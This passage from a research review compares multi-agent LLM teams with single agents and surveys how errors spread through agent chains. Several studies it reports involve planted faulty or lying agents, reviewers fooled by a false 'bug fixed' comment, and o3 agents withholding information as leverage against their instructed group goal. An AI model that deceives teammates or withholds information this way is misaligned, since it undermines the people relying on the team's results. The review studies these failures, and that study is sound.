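A low score doesn't prove that a model's judgment is poor, since the model might disagree with the researchers and be right. Two of the errors that Baig and colleagues found are harder to explain this way. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

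A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the test in *TASTE* gave the researchers too little time and the models too few resources. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used few tokens and apparently had no web search. A checker that could look up earlier work might do better.

Models have done much better at research decisions when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which another agent ran before reporting the results. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed more than twice as much computing for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as much). Comparing the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because designing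 experiments and comparing proposals are different skills. Still, a team choosing between research proposals may learn more from a small trial of each than from another agent's opinion.

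## How a team fails when members err, deceive or coordinate badly

When no checker catches an error, other agents draw conclusions from it and pass them on. How far the error spreads depends on which agents receive it and whether they can still see the evidence behind it.

### The path of one false statement

In the accounts example, suppose profit fell by $50 million, the same amount as the write-down, and wages rose by only $6 million. An agent reading the annual report takes a number from the wrong column and reports that wages rose by $60 million.

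In a chain, each agent passes its work only to the next. The reader sends figures to an analyst, who sends an explanation to a writer, who sends a draft to an editor. The analyst has the best chance of stopping the error, because it can open the page the reader cites. But if it accepts the figure, which is large enough to explain the whole fall, it has little reason to look for a write-down. The writer then receives a sentence about wages with no page number and turns it into a fluent paragraph for the editor.

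If the three later agents each had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, it would go uncaught 34% of the time (0.7³). If the chance drops to 10% for the writer and zero for the editor because they no longer see the evidence, it goes uncaught 63% of the time. Adding agents to a chain therefore gives little protection unless they pass on the evidence along with the claim.

A claim can also change as it passes between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracks single claims through chains of agents and describes how later agents may preserve, soften, correct, amplify or replace a false one. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes agents that repeat a false statement from agents that use it as a premise. In its model, a team has reached a false consensus once reliance on the statement stays above a set level for several rounds.

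An orchestrator would receive both the erroneous $60 million rise in wages from one agent and the $50 million write-down from another. Together these would explain more than twice the actual fall, so the orchestrator has a reason to ask for the page number. But it could also believe the wage figure and tell every agent to find out why wages rose so much, which would spread the error to the whole team at once.

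### Faults that researchers planted

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much damage one faulty agent does when the other agents don't know that anything is wrong. They created faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but slips in errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject instead alters the agent's messages before the others read them, by default changing a fifth of the lines in every message.

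The researchers tested six existing team designs, two for each of three structures, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as the underlying models. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging which of two chatbot replies was better.

| Structure | How messages flow | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent receives the work of several others | 5.5% |
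| Flat | Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives 9.2% and 12.1% for the hierarchical teams. Kim and colleagues also found that an orchestrator limits how much errors multiply.

The hierarchical designs may be more robust because the higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer, rather than because of the hierarchy itself. Huang and colleagues give much the same explanation. In one of these designs, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge still hears from a sound debater when the other is faulty. In the linear designs, the faulty agent writes the code, and no other agent writes a rival version. If this explanation is right, a chain in which two agents did each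 job would also be more robust.

These tests put the fault in an agent that does the work. In two of the designs, neither of them hierarchical, the researchers also put it in the agent that assigns the tasks, which did more damage. In one design, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty task-assigner and 29.3 with a faulty worker. In the other, the scores were 22.0 and 26.8. So an orchestrator probably protects a team much better from its workers' mistakes than from its own.

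Programming suffered most, with an average drop of 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic, 5.4% for judging replies and 4.7% for translation, because one wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one poor phrase still scores fairly well. Agents also trusted plain language too much. In one case, they spotted a bug in a piece of code but accepted the code when it included a comment that the bug had been corrected. The comment had this effect in all six designs.

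Obvious errors did less harm, and a few even helped. An agent that noticed a planted error asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed a bug that had been there from the start.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences: telling every agent to challenge the work it received, and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. In a linear team of three, a faulty agent had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two defences together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. This is encouraging, but planted errors are easy for such defences to catch, because they come from outside the model and even an inspector built on the same model is unlikely to share them.

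### One liar among four, and one fact among four

An agent that relies on others has to decide which of them to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this in two opposite situations.

In one test, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that matter. Nobody warns the agent that a source might be unreliable, but eventually a lie contradicts what the honest scouts report. Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

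Psychologists call the other situation a hidden profile. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three strengths of Ann's, and each knows a different strength of Ben's. Each agent sees three reasons to hire Ann and one to hire Ben, but together they have four to hire Ben. The group will choose Ben only if its members volunteer what they alone know and the others believe them.

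Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investments and property, with 400 runs per model. After a discussion, the majority of a Mythos 5 group voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that every member knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing the facts.

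Telling agents to be more suspicious helps against the liar and makes the hidden profile harder. A suspicious agent discounts claims that only one source makes. Many lies are claims of this sort, but so is every decisive fact in a hidden profile. Let *s* be the share of such lone claims that are false, and let *w* be the probability that an agent acts on one. The agent then goes wrong with probability

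*sw* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*),

where *sw* comes from believing lies and the rest from ignoring true facts. Say a fifth of lone claims are false. An agent that acts on 90% of them believes a lie in 18% of cases and ignores a true fact in 8%. If we make it more suspicious, so that it acts on only half of them, it believes a lie in 10% of cases but ignores a true fact in 40%. (A checker faces the same trade between missed errors and false alarms.)

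An agent can reduce both failures only if it can tell a liar's claim from a fact that only one agent holds. The liar's reports contradict those of other scouts, whereas the lone agent's fact is only unconfirmed. Checking a source's record and asking to see the document also help. Anthropic compares this with how courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness, and points out that agents have no reputation to lose. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that better judgment can reduce both failures, even though a general instruction to be more trusting or less trusting can't.

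### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model share habits as well as mistakes. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a computer game together, Anthropic started 30 copies at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name.

Identical choices can cause harm when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with little capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all resorted to retrying many times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. A single agent could have retried this way without causing much trouble. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

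Copies can also divide up work if they can communicate. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Using Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the forum group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents that Anthropic assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

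The coordinated team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but most of the team's advantage seems to have come from a larger budget and the freedom to choose where to look. About half of the flaws the team found lay outside the code that the independent agents had been told to search, and within that code the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary because only 12 flaws turned up in both sets. That is a generous reading, since those 12 are more than half of the independent agents' 21, and the agents found only nine that the team had not.

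The task also suits a team unusually well. If one agent misses a flaw, no other agent's work suffers.

### What goes wrong in ordinary runs

Experiments with planted faults and artificial games show which failures are possible, but not which are common. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in more than 1,600 traces, the records of what agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building teams. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Human annotators who applied the scheme separately reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model can apply the labels to large numbers of traces.

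Failures of system design come from the team's instructions, roles and rules for stopping. In one trace, the team was asked to write a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the game it wrote took pairs of coordinates instead.

When alignment between agents fails, information gets lost or agents work at cross purposes. In one case, an orchestrator told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. That agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address without mentioning this, and the login failed.

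Verification fails when nobody checks the result properly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier in the chain had any substance.

An error that appears often in traces may not be what makes a team fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to failed and successful runs. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agents needlessly repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones, and it had the largest gap of any label for this model and the two others. It is therefore a much better candidate for a cause than repetition, though a run that ends in a wrong answer will nearly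 always look badly verified in hindsight.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, similarly compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Even so, 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether a team recovers from its mistakes. This is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered.

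In comparisons of team designs, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made reasoning errors less often but suppressed a correct minority answer more often.

The scheme of Cemri and colleagues also omits some failures because it is based on teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some failures arise only when agents work for different people and hold private information.

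### Capable agents that cooperate badly

Three studies tested whether models that do well alone also do well together, using tasks in which all members have the same goal.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models by pairing each with a copy of itself to solve a small maze. Each agent had a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. The researchers also gave both maps to a single agent to see how hard it was just to combine them. Nearly every model did worse in a pair than alone.

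Some pairs failed because they never agreed on what their words meant. In one pair, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same either way, so nothing alerted them to the mix-up.

Which model spoke first mattered a lot. OpenAI's o3 opened by describing its whole map and explaining how it numbered the squares, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini opened vaguely. Together, they got 77% of the way to the goal on average when o3 began and 62% when GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini began, o3 tended to imitate its loose style. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini got only 39% of the way, but they did substantially better when o3 wrote only the first message.

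In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed nearly every obstacle to cooperation. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, played 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Asking was free, and an agent that shared a piece also kept it. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asks for everything it needs and answers every request completes about 204 tasks, which serves as the optimum.

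To find out why models fell short, the researchers had software handle either the requests or the replies. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the optimum.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software sends the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

The o3 agents did very well once they no longer had to answer requests, so they clearly understood the task. The problem was that they withheld information. About 39% of their private notes mentioned withholding it or using it as leverage, although the game had no trading. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled their output.

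Unwillingness is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95% of the requests they received from each other, yet they completed only a third as many tasks when software sent the requests. The software asked for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have had more requests than they could handle. Yadav and colleagues also report that more capable models were no more cooperative, but eight models are too few to establish that.

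Coding agents have to fit their work together, which is harder than passing on facts. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. A later version of the study reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same conditions.

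Messages did not significantly raise the success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29% of cases, compared with 51% otherwise. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still fail because they had never discussed what values the code should use.

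Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to look for causes. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns that its partner's planned edit will create a conflict, and the partner says it will make the edit anyway.

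On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may occur because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently, at the per-feature rate implied by the two-agent result, we would expect 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates are lower, so the agents probably also interfered with each other's work.

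### Which failures newer models have reduced

Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and several of the failures have since become less common. In May, the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published a rerun that found a much smaller loss from working in pairs. One agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and a pair with a shared code repository on 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and shared notes reached 61%. The shared repository and the task list may have helped as much as the newer models, because they let an agent see what its partner has done.

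Anthropic's experiment with the computer game compared models more directly, since every team had the same tools. Teams of up to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, proposing changes to a shared program. Teams built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Teams built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on each other's code and still got their changes accepted. No team produced a good game, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

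Newer models were also better at spotting the lying scout, and Mythos 5 did far better than the others on hidden profiles. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible goals for the same program, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

There is less sign of progress on coordination between unfamiliar agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to coordinate without agreeing on a method beforehand, as agents from different developers would have to. It used minimal tasks to isolate the causes of failure. Leading models still struggled, largely because they misunderstood the coordination problem and reasoned poorly about what their partner believed.

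## Teams compared with one agent given the same resources

A team can fail in all of these ways and still be worth using if it outperforms one agent given the same resources. Many published comparisons can't show this because they compare a team that calls the model ten or twenty times with an agent that calls it once. In tests by Choi and colleagues, for instance, debate did better than a single answer but worse than a plain vote that needed half as many calls.

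(Researchers who make these comparisons usually count a vote over repeated answers from one model as a single-agent method, because no call reads what another call wrote. The rest of this section follows them.)

### What to hold equal

Suppose five agents debate a question for two rounds. The question and each reply are 300 tokens long, and in the second round every agent also reads the other four replies. A fair baseline would be a vote over separate answers that together use the same resources as the debate, but the number of answers depends on how we measure those resources.

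| Resource that both sides get in equal amounts | Separate answers in the vote |
|---|---|
| Agents | 5 |
| Calls to the model | 10 |
| Tokens written | 10 |
| Money, if writing a token costs five times as much as reading one | 13 |
| All tokens, read and written | 20 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula for the last row. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, a debate uses as many tokens as

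*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes. Here that is 10 + 20 × ½ = 20. Time is different again, since with enough hardware all the votes can run at once and finish before the debate's second round.

Whether debate beats voting can depend on whether the two methods are given the same number of agents or the same number of tokens. Suppose a debate among five agents uses as many tokens as a vote among twenty. If the debate gets 72% of answers right, a vote among five gets 70% and a vote among twenty gets 73%, then debate wins at equal numbers of agents but loses at equal tokens.

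No experiment can equalise everything, but often it doesn't need to. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the two possible conclusions need different evidence. One single agent that does at least as well as the team with no more resources is enough to show that teamwork isn't worthwhile. To show that teamwork is worthwhile, the single agent must do worse than the team despite having at least as many resources.

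*PACE* audited nine studies and found 123 cases where a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote or another repeated-sampling method. In 53 of these cases, the team did no better than the repeated-sampling method. Across all comparisons with such methods or with matched budgets, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Teams were behind on average in eight of the studies and ahead in one.

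Studies that set out to give a team and a single agent equal resources can still fail to do so. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model working alone with a team of planner, executor and critic, all running on the same model. An automatic procedure improved the written instructions on each side, with the same limit on total calls for both. On 134 household tasks in a text-based world, the team then succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. But the team used 32.2 calls per task, 1.8 times the single agent's 18.0, so resources were equal only while the instructions were being improved. This makes the result worse for the team, because even with the extra calls its gain could easily be chance.

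*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) has a similar imbalance. It compares seven setups on ten benchmarks under the same step limits, but the setups still differ in how many calls they make and how many tokens they use.

### Where teams gained and where they lost

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested the five arrangements from the start of this report with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each arrangement with nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The table shows average success rates in percent.

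| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator | Agents that talk directly | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 50 | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| Web research | 100 | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office work | 100 | 63 | 62 | 66 | 56 |
| Software repair | 20 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 20 | 34 | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 100 | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 |

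Kim and colleagues report these results as relative changes, which run from +80.8% for orchestrated teams on financial analysis to −70.0% for independent agents on crafting. In percentage points, that is a gain of 28 and a loss of 40. Averaged over everything, teams came out 0.3% worse than single agents. (Hybrid teams scored within three points of the orchestrated ones on at least four of the six benchmarks.)

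The extremes seem to come from how well the work divides. For a financial question, one agent can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations. Crafting doesn't divide this way, and a single agent makes a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone onto the grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

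The independent agents did worst on most benchmarks, but this is weak evidence against voting, since these teams never took a vote.

The budgets are also less equal than they appear. Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. But single agents took an average of 7.2 turns, compared with 27.7 for orchestrated teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams. Orchestrated teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

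The teams' losses are more convincing than their gains. On crafting, teams did much worse despite taking more turns, so a lack of turns can't explain the loss. On financial analysis, a single agent could take at most ten steps, while three agents debating for three rounds could take 27 in total. A single agent with more steps might have achieved some of the 28-point gain.

### The 45% threshold

The best-known result from this study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from a statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. In that model, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

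0.040 − 0.236*z*,

where *z* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. The exact position is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their strictest test supports only a weaker claim. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they aren't independent. Once the researchers allow for this, the term that measures whether gains fade has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The term that remains significant, with a p-value of 0.004, shows only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, which is unsurprising. Their claim that teams do worse on tasks with many tools fails the same test, with a p-value of 0.205.

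They also report that the threshold was right in 94% of cases on the two benchmarks with 20 tasks each. We get the same figure from their published scores, 15 cases out of 16, if we compare each single agent with the best of its four teams. That comparison favours the teams. If each of the five arrangements solved a quarter of the tasks on average, the best of the four teams would still beat the single agent about 74% of the time by luck. In the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, the best team always beat it, but the average team beat it only six times.

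The losses above the threshold are better supported. In all seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or more, the average team did worse. Some of the drop could also be luck, since a high score on only 20 tasks often overstates an agent's ability. The 95% intervals extend about 20 points in each direction.

The fitted model explains 37% of the variance in held-out data. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried three newer language models on web research, the fitted model predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, and each time another team did better.

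| Model | One agent | Best team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

These results fit the idea that teams help less as the single agent improves. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. I'd treat it as a reason to measure the single agent before building a team. The team itself still needs a trial, since a task that divides well may be an exception.

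### Teams of strong and weak models

Running every agent on the strongest model is expensive, so designers may want to use it only where it helps most. Kim and colleagues tried this on the web research benchmark by giving the orchestrator and the agents under it different models.

| Orchestrator | Agents under it | Correct | Correct when all use the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 19% | 34% |
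| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | 21% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 43% or 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% or 32% |

The last column has two figures for Claude because the paper contradicts itself. One part gives 32% for the all-Sonnet-4.5 team, which would mean the weak orchestrator helped a lot, and another implies 43%, which would mean it hurt slightly. Mixing models clearly hurt the OpenAI and Google teams. It also hurt a team with a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator over GPT-5 agents, which scored 17%, the lowest of all, although both models are strong.

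In all three families, using the stronger model under the orchestrator worked better than using it as the orchestrator. The differences are only 2 to 5 points on 100 questions, so this is weak evidence at most.

Mixing stronger and weaker models did less harm among agents that talk directly and vote. Six mixed teams of this kind scored 2 points higher on average than teams that used only the stronger model. A team of two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano agent scored 56%, compared with 50% for three GPT-5 agents.

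### What "17 times more errors" means

Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two very different quantities. The task-level quantity is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents (a 63.0% failure rate against 53.4% for the single agent) and 1.01 for orchestrated teams.

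The other measure uses token counts from the agents' traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. This factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for agents that talk directly, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for orchestrated teams.

The larger error amplification numbers can't be ratios of failure rates, though people often quote them as if they were. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team could fail at most about 1.9 times as often. The technology site The Decoder reported that errors compound up to 17 times faster than with a single agent. Kim and colleagues themselves, in a January 2026 blog post for Google Research, described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

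The effects are also much smaller in the same study's separate count of factual errors. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent, while teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer on average. In the fitted model, the trace factor by itself doesn't significantly predict success (p = 0.66). The ranking may still be informative, since independent agents had the most failures on both measures, but 17.2 is not a reliable estimate of how often a team will be wrong.

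### An argument that one agent should always do as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from teams at equal compute. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass on. The team computes *M* from *C*. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory,

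I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the accounts example, a summary of the annual report can't reveal more about the fall in profit than the report does. So the lowest achievable error rate is never higher for an agent that reads *C* than for one that reads only *M*. The agent with the full context could always write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would.

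The theorem is correct, but it assumes an ideal reader. A real model may overlook the write-down in an 80,000-token report but notice it in a one-page summary, even though the summary contains less information.

The argument would also rule out the gains a single agent gets from reasoning before it answers. The agent computes that reasoning from the question, so the reasoning adds no information about the answer, but it still makes models more accurate because it gives them more computation. Messages between agents could help in the same way, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they help more or less than the same number of tokens in one agent's own reasoning.

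Tran and Kiela recognise that real models use their context imperfectly, and they predict that teams will catch up with a single agent when that agent uses its context poorly.

A team could also gain information if its members see different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on such a task and found that it beat a vote that used fewer resources, but scored below both random guessing among the four options and a version in which the agents received messages with mismatched content. The agents had useful facts to share, but exchanging messages didn't help them find the answer.

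### The same budget for thinking

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require several linked facts. They ran four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before its final answer. A single agent could use all of these tokens in one call, while a team had to divide them. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

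| Thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

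With a budget of 100 tokens, no system had enough tokens for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was 3 points ahead of the best team. At 10,000, its lead was 0.3 points, and three of the five teams were within a point of it. The word "outperform" in the paper's title is therefore fair for small budgets but not for large ones.

The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. On the harder set of questions, at 10,000 tokens, the Llama model got 41.7% right alone and 36.0% with the best team. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, got 42.8% alone and 45.8% with debate, though that difference could be due to chance.

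The budgets were upper limits, and agents often used far less. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 220 to 290 tokens of reasoning when it worked alone and about 480 to 570 in a chain. The single agent did better while apparently reasoning less, though Tran and Kiela warn that Google's token counts for these models are only approximate. They also found that asking a single Gemini agent to consider several interpretations before answering often raised its score, so the plain single agent wasn't always using its budget well.

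The researchers then corrupted the text that Qwen received and compared a single agent with a chain, both with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead. At 50% the two were close, and at 70% the chain was clearly better. Blanking out tokens gave a similar crossover. But when they deleted tokens, the single agent was still slightly ahead at the heaviest level, and when they added irrelevant sentences, it stayed ahead throughout. The chain helped with misleading or garbled text, which is a different problem from long text. The chain was the weakest team at the largest budget, so another team might have caught up with the single agent at a lower level of corruption.

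The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora has objected that budgets like these fit within a single call. This seems right. Ten thousand tokens take up little of a modern context window, so a team cannot benefit from giving each agent a shorter history. In Vals AI's test, a single agent building a web application re-read a median of 55 million tokens. Tran and Kiela's results are good evidence against splitting a short reasoning problem among agents, but much weaker evidence about work that fills one agent's context many times over.

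### A test that favours teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion at equal compute. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and measured compute as estimated running time. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times as much compute, the best vote reached 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture of agents 71.4%. (This mixture used copies of one model.)

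The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are small compared with the 95% intervals, which extend about 3 points on each side of every score. Debate and mixture of agents also had more settings to vary, such as the number of agents and rounds, so they had more chances to score high by luck on the same 1,000 questions. The case for teams depends more on the overall pattern, in which mixtures did better than votes across many settings and also did well on another benchmark and with a smaller model.

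*PACE* reran this comparison on MMLU-Pro with a different model and equal tokens. Neither debate nor mixture of agents beat the vote, and debate finished 1.5 points behind. How compute is measured may explain some of the conflict. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one, so a team's reading adds many tokens but relatively little running time. This can't be the whole explanation. Wunderlich and colleagues' vote stopped improving at about ten answers, so more votes wouldn't have closed the gap.

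The conflict with Tran and Kiela is easier to understand:

- **The task.** Tran and Kiela's questions need a chain of linked facts, and an agent that loses track of one link gets the answer wrong. An exam with listed options gives a model several complete solutions to compare.
- **The opponent.** Wunderlich and colleagues' teams had to beat a vote over short solutions. Tran and Kiela's had to beat one uninterrupted line of reasoning.
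- **The budget.** Tran and Kiela divided a fixed allowance among the agents, so each could think less. Wunderlich and colleagues let every agent write a full solution and counted the total.

The type of model probably matters most. Llama 3.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers, so extra calls are the main way to give it more computation. It was less accurate when asked to revise its own answers than when it answered once. A reasoning model can use more computation on its own, but Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any reasoning models.

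Their results also offer some practical guidance. With less than about three times the compute of a single answer, a vote was the best choice. Above that, mixtures did best when they had one more agent than layers, and debates did best with more agents and only two rounds. As in Kim and colleagues' mixed teams, the agents that did the work mattered more than the one that combined it. A mixture with large models proposing answers and a small one writing the final answer scored 69.6%, while the reverse scored 52.9%. (The proposers wrote 15 of every 16 texts, so a weak proposer does far more damage than a weak final writer.)

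Model size mattered more than how the agents were arranged. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% with a single answer, while no arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53%, even with more compute. A designer with money to spend should therefore try a better model before adding agents.

### How far this applies to current models

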